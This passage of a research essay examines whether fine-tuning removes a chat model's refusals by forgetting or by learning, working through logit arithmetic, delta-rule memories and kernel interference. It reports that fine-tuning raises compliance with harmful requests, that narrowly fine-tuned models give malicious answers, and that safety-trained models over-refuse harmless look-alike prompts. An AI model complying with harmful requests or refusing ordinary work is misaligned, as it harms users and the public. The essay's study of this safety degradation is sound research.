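# Forgetting or Learning: What Happens When Fine-Tuning Removes a Model's Refusals

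## How a chat model learns to refuse, and two accounts of how it stops

Chat models such as ChatGPT usually refuse to help with requests involving fraud or weapons. Developers deliberately train models to refuse in a late stage of training, but this behavior often weakens when someone trains the model further, even on material that has nothing to do with harm. Researchers have reproduced the effect many times since 2023, but they disagree about how to describe it. Some say the model forgets its rule about harmful requests, while others say the further training teaches it something that competes with the rule or contradicts it. These may be two different events or two descriptions of one event, and the same question applies to learning in neural networks generally. Refusals are a convenient case for studying it because they are easy to count.

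### From next words to refusals

A large language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next word in a text. Wollowski (2024) gives an example in *Transformers*, a set of university course notes, of a text that breaks off after "Thanks for all the". The model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other word it could produce. To write a reply, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

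The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate word and converts these scores into probabilities only at the last step. The conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose a reply to some harmful request could open in only two ways, with "Sorry" (logit 5) or with "Sure" (logit 3). The probability of "Sorry" is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or about 88%. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 105 and 103 would also give 88%. "Sorry" can therefore become unlikely because its own logit falls or because the logit of "Sure" rises. A good part of the dispute arises because someone who sees only the replies cannot tell which of the two happened.

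Training reduces an error. For a single word, the error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next in the text. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A gradient step changes all the weights slightly, in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step that improves the answer to a question about cooking can also shift the answer to a question about poisons.

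Developers first run this procedure over a very large amount of text, which produces a "base model" that continues text fluently but has not been trained to refuse. Safety training comes later. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines it as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies that human raters prefer. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues trained their models on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and on another 5,000 prompts that only look harmful to keep the models from refusing too much.

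Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, usually narrower dataset. Safety training technically qualifies, but here the term means later training that adapts a finished chat model to a company's needs, such as customer service. Fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimizes the sum of −log *p*(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the new examples, where θ is the weights before fine-tuning. If none of those examples involves a harmful request, the sum doesn't measure refusals, so they can collapse without increasing it.

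Safety training may teach a chat model something simpler than a rule. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies from two chat models and found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions opened with the same few words. For ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies. They then trained a model to answer every harmful prompt with one stock refusal and, for comparison, with one irrelevant sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 gradient steps. On this evidence, a stock refusal is close to a memorized string, quick to learn and easy to overwrite. Refusals that discuss the particular request behaved differently in training, and Zhang and colleagues recommend them as more durable, but further fine-tuning weakened them too. In three test settings, the share of harmful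 replies rose from between 11% and 35% to between 59% and 70%.

### The finding and its confirmations

The classic report, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023), found that fine-tuning two leading chat models of the day on harmless, widely used data made them comply with many more harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmful data increased their compliance far more.

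Later work has made fine-tuning on harmless data look worse for safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. The results varied considerably, in one case from 73% to 82% of harmful requests fulfilled, but every combination of model and dataset produced a model less safe than the original. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that complied with at most 7% of harmful test requests, including some that complied with none after extra safety training. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, all of them complied with roughly 60% or more. Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, adds that successive rounds of fine-tuning compound the risk.

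The size of the effect depends on the fine-tuning task, though. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2 model on school mathematics, it complied with 66% of harmful prompts, compared with 6% when they instead trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative. Most of these experiments used open models with at most eight billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

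### Forgetting, or something else

Qi and colleagues had already offered two explanations. Harmless fine-tuning might cause catastrophic forgetting, an effect psychologists described as early as 1989, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new. Or being helpful and being harmless might inherently conflict, so that training a model to do one makes it worse at the other.

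*Unforgotten Safety* argues that fine-tuned models forget their refusals, mostly on the evidence that remedies for forgetting work. One remedy replays stored harmful prompts during fine-tuning and keeps the model's logits on them close to their old values. It cut compliance after the mathematics training from 66% to 0.5%. This is weaker evidence for forgetting than it seems, since constant rehearsal would protect refusals just as well if fine-tuning were teaching the model a competing lesson. Remedies without rehearsal are a better test, and their results were mixed. A method that keeps the network's internal activity on the new task near its earlier state held compliance to 2.7%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, left it at 44.8%, though it is perhaps the most direct remedy for forgetting of those tested.

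Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, conclude that generic catastrophic forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss of refusals. They studied representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode features of a model's input, and focused on a small set that causes refusal. As fine-tuning went on, harmful prompts activated these patterns less and less, the patterns themselves shifted, and a growing share of each update acted directly on them. They interpret this as specific damage to the mechanism behind refusal rather than the general degradation they would expect from generic forgetting.

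The two papers contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri drew their conclusion from a model being fine-tuned on harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues agree that forgetting is only part of the cause in that case, because the new data conflict with what the model learned before. They attribute the loss of refusals to forgetting alone when the data are harmless. Machinery that fine-tuning has displaced also sounds much like something forgotten, even if it is not forgotten "generically".

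Some of the disagreement is about what "forgetting" means. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines it as accuracy on a first task before training on a second, minus accuracy on the first task afterwards. Scores on a safety task, a test of social bias, dropped 43 points after training on science questions, while science scores dropped one point when the order was reversed. But a model that had learned to do the opposite of its first task would also count as having forgotten it, so this measure cannot be used to decide between the two accounts.

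Guo and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" more narrowly, for longer fine-tuning runs in which general knowledge declines along with refusals. They treat the early collapse of refusals as something else. Their own results make this distinction less clear, because general knowledge also declined in the short run. Llama-3.1's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% in that run, and to 28% in the longer one.

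### What "the model no longer refuses" can mean

Three different states of a model can lie behind the same compliant reply.

- **An erased rule** is one whose internal basis is gone. The model treats a harmful request like any other.
- **An outweighed rule** still has its internal basis but no longer determines the output, because something else pushes harder toward compliance.
- **A contrary rule** responds to the old trigger with the opposite behavior. The model complies because the request is harmful.

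The two-word example shows how they differ. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives the logit of "Sorry" and then that of "Sure".

| State of the rule | Harmful request | Chance of refusal | Harmless request | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, 3 | 88% | 1, 3 | 12% |
| Erased | 1, 3 | 12% | 1, 3 | 12% |
| Outweighed | 5, 7 | 12% | 1, 7 | 0.2% |
| Contrary | 1, 5 | 2% | 1, 3 | 12% |

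Harmfulness adds 4 to the logit of "Sorry" when the rule is intact and nothing when the rule is erased. In the outweighed case, it still adds 4 to "Sorry", but "Sure" has gained 4 on every request. Under the contrary rule, harmfulness adds 2 to "Sure". The erased and outweighed rows are identical on harmful requests, and a tester who only counts refusals on those requests would have trouble distinguishing even the contrary row from the other two.

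Researchers have interpreted real models in more than one of these ways. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the 2023 experiments, favors erasure, in which fine-tuning removes guardrails and exposes behavior that was already there without adding new bad behavior. It favors this account because the models went on to comply with kinds of request that were absent from the fine-tuning data. But a newly learned habit of complying with everything would spread just as widely, and it would outweigh the refusal rule without erasing it. Guo and colleagues found something like this in their fine-tuned model. The logits of refusal words still rose as a harmful prompt passed through the network, but the logits of compliant words rose earlier and further.

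Researchers have a similar disagreement about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad material (computer code with security holes, for example) starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared such a model with the chat model it came from and with the original base model. The base model and the fine-tuned one gave a sample malicious reply similarly high probabilities, and the chat model gave it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning wore away earlier alignment and let the base model's behavior return. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree after the same kind of fine-tuning. That model could not have lost a trained habit of refusing, so the result is hard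 to reconcile with Giordani's explanation. The finding bears on refusal loss only by analogy, but it shows that bad behavior after fine-tuning is not necessarily a return of earlier behavior.

Clear cases of a model learning a contrary rule are harder to find. Harmless fine-tuning data give a model little chance to learn one, because they never include the harmful requests that used to trigger refusals. Data full of compliant answers to harmful requests could teach a contrary rule, but they could also just teach the model to comply with every request.

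### Two senses of "passive"

Passivity is an ambiguous test of whether a model forgot its refusals or learned to stop refusing. Forgetting sounds more passive than learning, but "passive" has two senses here, and a loss can be passive in one and not the other.

In the stricter sense, a passive loss happens without any pressure from data. Very little in a neural network works like this, because weights stay where they are until a training step moves them. The closest thing to it is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, whatever the examples contain. Fraser and colleagues took the questions from their harmless datasets, had a model write its own answers, and fine-tuned the same model on those. The procedure was the same as before, but the answers now contained little that was new to the model. Harmful compliance ended up only slightly above where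 it began, far below the level that human-written answers produced. So most of the damage came from the pressure of unfamiliar data rather than from the fine-tuning procedure itself.

In the looser sense, a loss of refusals is passive if the training data change the weights but are not aimed at refusals. Harmless fine-tuning fits this description. Some ordinary examples might still push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the ordinary examples that did this least. When they chose the examples by one of their two ranking methods, the models kept more of their refusals than after fine-tuning on a random selection, but still complied with over half of the harmful requests. So a push in the harmful direction makes the loss worse, but the loss does not depend on it.

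A model that stops refusing after harmless fine-tuning has therefore lost the behavior passively only in the looser sense, not the stricter one. The loss can be described as forgetting, because nobody was trying to remove the behavior, or as learning, because training still put pressure on it.

The same gradient steps can be described as forgetting the rule or as learning something else, which raises the question of whether the two descriptions ever refer to different events. On one view they do not, because each step makes a new answer more likely by making an old one less likely. A second view distinguishes them by cause, so that the model learned if the new examples concerned refusals and forgot if they merely disturbed them. On a third view, the change counts as forgetting only if the internal basis of the rule is gone. On the fourth, the test is how the model behaves in situations the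 fine-tuning never covered, where a model without the rule should act differently from a model with the opposite rule.

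## The view that erasing and writing are a single act

The simplest of the four views is that a model that stops refusing has undergone a single change, which "forgot" and "learned" both describe. Support for this view comes more from arithmetic than from experiments on chat models. Gradient steps move a model from an old answer toward a new one, and it is hard to find a separate act of removal within a step. This is easy to check in a memory small enough to work out by hand.

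### One step in a small memory

A linear memory is a grid of numbers, S, that stores answers under keys. Keys and answers are both short lists of numbers. Looking up a key k means multiplying it into the grid, which gives the reading Sᵀk (the raised T swaps rows and columns). If the right answer is v, a common measure of the error is half the squared distance between the reading and v, or ½‖Sᵀk − v‖². The gradient of this error with respect to S is k(Sᵀk − v)ᵀ, and a gradient step of size β subtracts β times the gradient:

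S_new = S − βk(Sᵀk − v)ᵀ

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain S gives

S_new = (I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves S as it was. This is the delta rule. The part −βkkᵀS is the erase term. For a key of length 1, it takes away a share β of whatever the memory returned for k. The part βkvᵀ is the write term, and it puts in the same share of the new answer. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe the rule in these terms, as subtracting the old value before writing the new one. That sounds like forgetting followed by learning.

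Suppose the memory stores "refuse" as (1, 0) and "comply" as (0, 1). Suppose also that the key for some harmful request is (1, 0), so looking it up returns the first row of S, and that this row holds "refuse". A training example then gives "comply" as the right answer, with β = 0.5. The erase term removes half of "refuse", changing the reading by (−0.5, 0), and the write term adds half of "comply", changing it by (0, 0.5). The new reading is (0.5, 0.5).

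This division depends on where zero is. If zero is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where a memory leans toward neither answer, the stored answer becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the target becomes (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting half of the stored answer and adding half of the target each change the reading by (−0.25, 0.25), so the erase and write terms are the same vector. The memory still ends up at (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates. Other choices of zero divide the step differently.

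| Answers measured from | Erase term | Write term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty memory, (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| The old answer, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| The target, (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The same holds for any reading r, target v and zero m. The total change is −β(r − m) + β(v − m), which equals β(v − r) because m cancels. The whole change counts as learning if m is set to the old answer r, and as forgetting if m is set to the target v. One zero may suit refusals better than the others, but the reason for preferring it has to come from outside the update.

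For a memory of this kind, an engineer could fairly object that (0, 0) is hardly arbitrary, because an empty memory returns it. The objection is weaker for a chat model, whose output has no empty state because the probabilities of its possible answers always sum to one.

### The same step in probabilities

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what one gradient step does to the logits when training adjusts only a model's last layer. Write z for the list of logits, p for the list of probabilities, and e for a list with 1 in the place of the trained answer and 0 everywhere else. With step size η,

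z_new = z − η(p − e)

The update has the same two parts as the delta rule. −ηp lowers every answer in proportion to its current probability, +ηe raises the trained answer, and η sets the strength of both.

Suppose refusing has a logit of 2 and complying has a logit of 0, so the probability of refusal is 0.88. A step of size 1 toward compliance subtracts 0.881 from the refusal logit and adds the same amount to the compliance logit. The new logits are 1.119 and 0.881, and the probability of refusal falls to 0.56.

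Only the gap between the logits affects the probabilities, and the step shrank that gap from 2 to 0.238. The model would behave in exactly the same way if refusing had stayed at 2 while complying rose to 1.762, or if complying had stayed at 0 while refusing fell to 0.238. The model's behavior therefore gives no basis for saying that the step did equal amounts of erasing and writing, since "refusal went down" and "compliance went up" both describe the narrower gap.

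A researcher can read a network's logits and report which one moved, but on the single-act view it has no consequences which one did. An erased rule and an outweighed rule can look different to the researcher and still give the same chance of refusal on a harmful request. Their effects differ only on other prompts. Guo and colleagues found that the logits of refusal words rose inside a compliant model, which shows how the gap between logits came about, but only the gap affects what the user sees.

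When there are only two possible answers, even training a model to "stop refusing" and training it to "start complying" amount to the same thing. Penalizing refusal reverses the sign in the formula, so that z_new = z + η(p − e), where e now marks refusal. If the logits start at 2 for refusing and 0 for complying, a penalty of size 1 lowers the refusal logit by 0.119 and raises the compliance logit by 0.119. Rewarding compliance moved them in the same direction, but about seven times as far. A penalty of size 7.4 would match the reward.

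### Removing an answer installs another

A real model can give more than two replies, and a developer can penalize the old answer without specifying a replacement. Some unlearning methods work this way. If forgetting without learning is possible at all, it should be possible with these methods.

Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.90, complies with probability 0.08 and gives an off-topic reply with probability 0.02. A step of size 10 that only penalizes refusal lowers the refusal logit by 1. It also raises the logit of complying by 0.8 and that of the off-topic reply by 0.2, because the formula divides the increase between them in proportion to their current probabilities. The new probabilities are about 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05, so compliance is about four times as likely as before, even though no training example contained a compliant answer.

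For comparison, a step of size 1 that rewards compliance and has no term for refusal gives about 0.62, 0.34 and 0.03. Pure removal and pure instruction therefore give nearly the same result. They differ slightly on the off-topic reply, which is weak evidence against the single-act view. With three or more answers, "away from refusal" and "toward compliance" are different directions, even if both remove one thing and install another.

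Ren and Sutherland showed that much of the probability a penalty removes from one answer goes to whichever other answer was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. For the simple model above, they proved that the penalized answer always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The effect on the remaining answers depends on the starting probabilities. If all answers start out equally likely, the unpenalized ones share the gain equally. If one answer dominates, as is common in language models, it can take probability from all the others as well as from the penalized one.

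*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuitive reason why training against one answer can raise the logit of the leading answer. An answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all answers, so a training step can make an answer less likely by lowering its logit or by increasing that sum. The exponential function grows fastest where it is already large, so raising the leading answer's logit is the efficient way to increase the sum.

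The effect is worst when the penalized answer was already unlikely. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Sampled Token* that penalizing the top answer can flatten a distribution, while penalizing a lower-ranked one can sharpen it. The refusal example is mild because the penalty fell on refusal, the top answer, and both alternatives gained. If the penalty instead falls on the off-topic reply, with a step of size 1, the probability of refusal rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and that of the off-topic reply drops from 0.02 to 0.003. Compliance was not penalized, but it drops from 0.08 to 0.04, a larger loss than the off-topic reply's.

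Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. After prolonged training, both answers tend to become less likely, which had puzzled several research groups. Ren and Sutherland tracked many other replies, including paraphrases and random sentences, and those became less likely too. The missing probability had gone to the sequence of words that the model already ranked highest at each point. The logarithm of that sequence's probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log probability of the answers the model was trained to give had risen only from −130 to −90.

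The explanation also led to an odd prediction. If the damage comes from penalizing unlikely answers, first training the model to give the rejected answers should make the later penalty less harmful. Ren and Sutherland tested this, and the prediction held up. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its replies in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 in 60%.

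Later work attributes squeezing to the conversion of logits to probabilities. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple classifier, without a deep network or any language. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) restates the effect as a lemma and derives a training change that weakens it. Developers can therefore reduce squeezing, but any probability the penalized answer loses must still go to other answers.

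Penalties can install valuable behavior. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems by penalizing wrong solutions and never rewarding right ones. One was Qwen3-4B, which has a mode for working through a problem at length before answering. After training with that mode off, it solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it reached with the mode on. Training it only by rewarding right solutions did not improve it.

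*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) uses results like this one to argue that, in general, a developer who rules out enough bad answers need not specify the good ones, because probability moves to the remaining answers. That works if the model's other likely answers are good. But when a model has just been penalized for refusing a harmful request, the most likely remaining answer may well be the harmful one.

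These results partly support the single-act view. They show that a penalty cannot make one answer less likely without making others more likely, but not that the model acquires anything new. Zhu and colleagues say that penalty-only training refines a model's existing knowledge and does not introduce entirely new behaviors. Someone who thinks of learning as gaining new content could accept these results and still call the penalty a form of forgetting that exposes answers the model could already give. A defender of the single-act view would have to reply that learning is only a change in the probabilities of answers, a claim the arithmetic doesn't settle.

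Experiments that separate rewards from penalties give more reason to doubt the view. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO into a part that raises preferred answers and a part that lowers rejected ones, and removes each in turn. On material like the training data, the raising part accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final state. The lowering part had no clear effect of that kind on this material, but late in training it shaped the final state on unfamiliar material. If the two parts were interchangeable, removing either one should have had much the same effect.

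This is partly because, when a reward and a penalty of equal strength apply to the same prompt, the terms containing p cancel. The rewarded answer's logit rises, the penalized answer's falls, and no other logit changes. Ren notes that in whole sentences this happens only at the first word, because after that the two answers have different beginnings. In a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 words, Ren found that rewards alone flattened the model's predictions, whereas rewards paired with penalties concentrated them on a few words. Rewards and penalties therefore have different effects, though each both removes and installs behavior.

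### Memories that erase and write separately

Some engineers have built memories with separate controls for erasing and writing, which is a more direct reply to the single-act view. They work on linear attention, which needs less computation than the mechanism most language models use to draw on earlier parts of a text. A standard model keeps a growing record of every earlier word, while a linear attention model keeps a single grid of fixed size and updates it at each word. In many recent designs, the grid is the S of the small memory above, and the delta rule updates it. The algebra is the same, but these gradient steps take place while the model processes text, so S is a working memory and not part of the model's trained weights.

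Because the grid has a fixed size, stored items interfere with one another in long texts, and the model has to clear some of them out. The delta rule offers only β for this purpose. Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced β with an erase gate, b, and a write gate, w. Each is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes afresh at every word. Treating each gate as one number for simplicity, a memory that returns r for some key will return the following after the update:

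(1 − b)r + wv

In the refusal example, b = w = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), as before. Setting b = 1 and w = 0 gives (0, 0), which erases the refusal and writes nothing in its place. Setting b = 0 and w = 1 gives (1, 1), which writes compliance and leaves the refusal fully stored. The ordinary delta rule cannot reach either state in one step, because varying β only moves the reading along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while two gates can move it anywhere in the square.

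With separate gates, the choice of zero also matters. If the memory measures its answers from some other point m, the same rule returns (1 − b)r + wv + (b − w)m. The last term vanishes when b equals w, so the choice made no difference earlier. When b and w differ, changing the zero changes the reading. The machine's builders therefore had to decide what counts as empty, and that decision makes the amount a step erased a fact about the machine.

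Gated DeltaNet-2 still erases only under the key it is writing to. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, independently chosen address where the model can clear old content before it writes. This would help when a text corrects an earlier fact or reassigns a variable and the outdated entry is stored under another key. The erase step is itself a gradient step on the error ½‖Sᵀe‖², where e now stands for the address to clear.

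Formally, pure erasure is still the delta rule, with zero as the target, so a defender of the single-act view can describe it as writing a blank. But a blank entry in this kind of memory adds nothing to later readings, so it is reasonable to call it an absence. None of a chat model's possible replies is blank in this sense. A model with equal logits for every reply would still produce one.

Both teams compared their designs with Kimi Delta Attention, which uses a single β for erasing and writing. The scores are percentages, and the models in each row had the same training.

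| Design and model size | Test | Kimi Delta Attention | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion weights | Common-sense average | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion weights | Finding one of several stored items in a long text | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, 31.6 billion weights | Average over knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention, 2.5 billion weights | Average of six benchmarks | 27.8 | 28.4 |
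| Erase-then-Delta Attention, 25 billion weights | Average of six benchmarks | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| The same, after more training on long texts | Average of six benchmarks | 58.3 | 58.5 |

Most of the gains are around one point. The one large gain is in retrieval, where items share limited space and selective erasing should help most. But on another retrieval test at the same text length, the older Gated DeltaNet, which also has a single β, scored 60.6, while its successor scored 31.8. Li and colleagues compared the two new designs at 2.5 billion weights, and theirs led by 0.3 points. That is weak evidence that their design is better, because their scores average two evaluations of the same trained model and so leave out the variation between training runs.

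Gated DeltaNet-2 also differs from Kimi Delta Attention in two ways at once. It separates erasing from writing, and it replaces one number with two long lists, which gives it finer control in general. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues reduced the erase gate to a single number and left the write gate as a list, the common-sense average fell to 52.5, barely above Kimi Delta Attention. Reducing the write gate instead lowered the average less, to 52.8. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing precisely what to erase. Another variant did not subtract old content, so new items were added on top of old ones, and it scored between 7 and 18 points lower than the full design on three retrieval tests.

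Trained models also use the separate controls. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of the erase address and the write key on a scale where 1 means that they point along the same line, and found an average of 0.105, close to what two unrelated directions would give. Training could have made the two match if the model had no need to erase in one place and write in another. The model relied on the independent erase step most where its memory otherwise faded slowly, which is where outdated content would linger. The separate erase step did not improve every kind of recall. Kimi Delta Attention was better at returning older items from their original keys, and Li and colleagues describe their erase step as a clean-up mechanism for certain conditions.

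Erasing and writing are therefore distinct in a system that has separate parameters for each, but ordinary gradient descent does not separate them. When a developer fine-tunes a chat model, the same learning rate, η, multiplies the part of the step that lowers the probability of the model's present answers and the part that raises the probability of the trained one. Developers can separate the two a little by giving penalties more weight than rewards, as Zhu and colleagues do in one of their methods, but each penalty still writes something. Weight decay comes closer to a separate way of erasing, but it probably explains little of the loss of refusals, because that loss was slight when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers.

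So when a harmful prompt is itself in the fine-tuning data, there is no answer to whether a given step removed the refusal or installed the compliance. The argument applies much less to harmless fine-tuning, where the data contains no harmful prompts and the model's answers to them change only as a side effect.

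## The view that the cause of the change decides

On the second view, whether a model unlearned or forgot its refusals depends on why they disappeared. The model unlearned its refusals if it could fit the new examples only by giving them up, for instance because the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers. It forgot them if they disappeared as a side effect, meaning that its answer changed on a prompt that was not in the training data, or because of random noise or weights decaying toward zero. This is close to the everyday use of the words. We say that a pianist has learned something when she changes a fingering on a teacher's advice, but that she has forgotten the fingering if she loses it during a year of playing only the guitar.

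Side effects are the hard case, because the training data cause them only indirectly.

### How a step on one prompt changes the answer to another

Ren and Sutherland study this indirect influence in language models with a formula for a single gradient step. Let x be the prompt in the current training example, y the answer the model should give to it, and x′ any other prompt. Write π(x′) for the list of probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers to x′. A step of size η changes the logarithms of these probabilities by approximately

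Δ log π(x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The terms are easiest to read from right to left. G is the gap between the model's current probabilities for x and the answer it is being trained to give, the same p − e that appears in the update for a single prompt. It sets the direction and strength of the push and shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of that answer.

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a step on x moves the logits for x′. It is the product of two gradients, one for each prompt, of the logits with respect to every weight. K is large if the same weights affect both prompts in similar ways. With a vocabulary of V words, K is a V × V table of numbers, which researchers often summarize by its overall size.

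A turns changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities for x′, from each logit's change.

Ren derives the formula by treating the model as linear over one small step. The change in the log probabilities is then their gradient times the change in the weights. The change in the weights is −η times the gradient of the error on x, and the chain rule splits the product into A, K and G. The approximation leaves out a term of order η², which Ren ignores for single small steps. In a network that classified handwritten digits, a step on a picture of a 4 also made the label "4" more likely for a picture of a 9 but hardly changed the network's output for a 0.

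Suppose a model's reply to a harmless question starts with "Sure" with probability 0.88 and "Sorry" with probability 0.12, and a training step rewards "Sure". G is then 0.12 for "Sorry" and −0.12 for "Sure". Suppose also that the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.88, and that ηK multiplies G by 1. On the harmful prompt, the step lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 0.12 and raises that of "Sure" by 0.12, so the probability of refusal falls to about 0.85. If K were zero, it would stay at 0.88.

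G may also explain why refusals barely weakened when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own answers. Each answer still leaves a gap, but if the answers come from the model's own probabilities, the gaps roughly cancel on average, so K transmits little change.

### Kernel overlap as a theory of forgetting

Three years before Ren and Sutherland's paper, Doan, Bennani and colleagues used the kernel to explain why networks forget (*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, 2021). They assumed that K stays fixed during training, as it does in theory for extremely wide networks, and measured forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in a model's predictions on an old task.

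Under this assumption, each task's predictions are sensitive to weight changes along its own set of directions. Doan and colleagues proved that forgetting depends on how strongly the old predictions vary along their directions, how much those directions overlap with the new task's, and how much of the new task the model still has to learn. If the two sets are at right angles, training on the new task does not change the old predictions. Their upper bound on forgetting grows with the square of the cosine of the smallest angle between the sets, so the bound at 60° is a quarter of the bound at full alignment. Similar tasks interfere most because training on an unrelated task has little effect on the old predictions.

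Real language models are not infinitely wide, so how well the theory applies to them depends on how stable K is in practice. In Ren's digit network, the size of K changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed roughly the same after an unsettled early phase. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that in fine-tuned language models, too, the kernel changed in size but hardly in direction. Its similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99, where 1 means identical. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) treats it as a reasonable hypothesis that two examples influence each other after pretraining much as they did during it. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), developers can also keep a model close to the fixed-kernel regime by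 adding a pull toward its pretrained weights.

### Generalization works the same way

The main objection to dividing changes by cause is that K also produces most of what people value in learning. Training a model to refuse 1,000 harmful prompts is useful only if the model also refuses similar ones. Those further refusals change the answers to prompts outside the training data, so they too are side effects by the definition above.

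Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that the same safety training had both welcome and unwelcome side effects. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Lu and colleagues measured K for the first word of the reply, which largely determines whether the model will refuse. K between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high throughout training. When the researchers first trained the model to separate its internal activity on the two groups, which lowers K between them, it refused fewer look-alikes and kept most of its safety.

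Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, had already defined the good and bad outcomes by the dot product of the error gradients on two examples. They call the outcome transfer if the product is positive, meaning that learning one example improves the answer to the other, and interference if it is negative, meaning that learning one makes the answer to the other worse. They use "unlearning" and "forgetting" interchangeably for the result of interference.

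The sign of this number depends on which answer counts as correct. In the example above, the step on the harmless question lowers the log probability of "Sorry" on the harmful prompt by about 0.03 and raises that of "Sure" by about 0.21. The same step counts as interference if the model ought to refuse the harmful prompt and as transfer if it ought to comply. Doan and colleagues avoid this choice by squaring the changes, but their measure then also counts an improvement in the old answers as forgetting.

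A defender of the view could reply with a counterfactual test that holds the model's answers to harmful prompts fixed during fine-tuning and checks whether the model can still fit the new examples. If it can, the examples did not require it to lose its refusals. The model will fail the test if the examples include harmful requests with compliant answers. This factual difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning data does not depend on whether anyone likes the outcome.

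But the new examples don't require useful generalization either. A model could fit the 1,000 refusals it was trained on perfectly without refusing anything else. The test separates changes the training examples require from changes they don't, but it gives no reason to call an unrequired loss of refusals "forgetting" and an unrequired gain "learning".

### Side effects that grow during training

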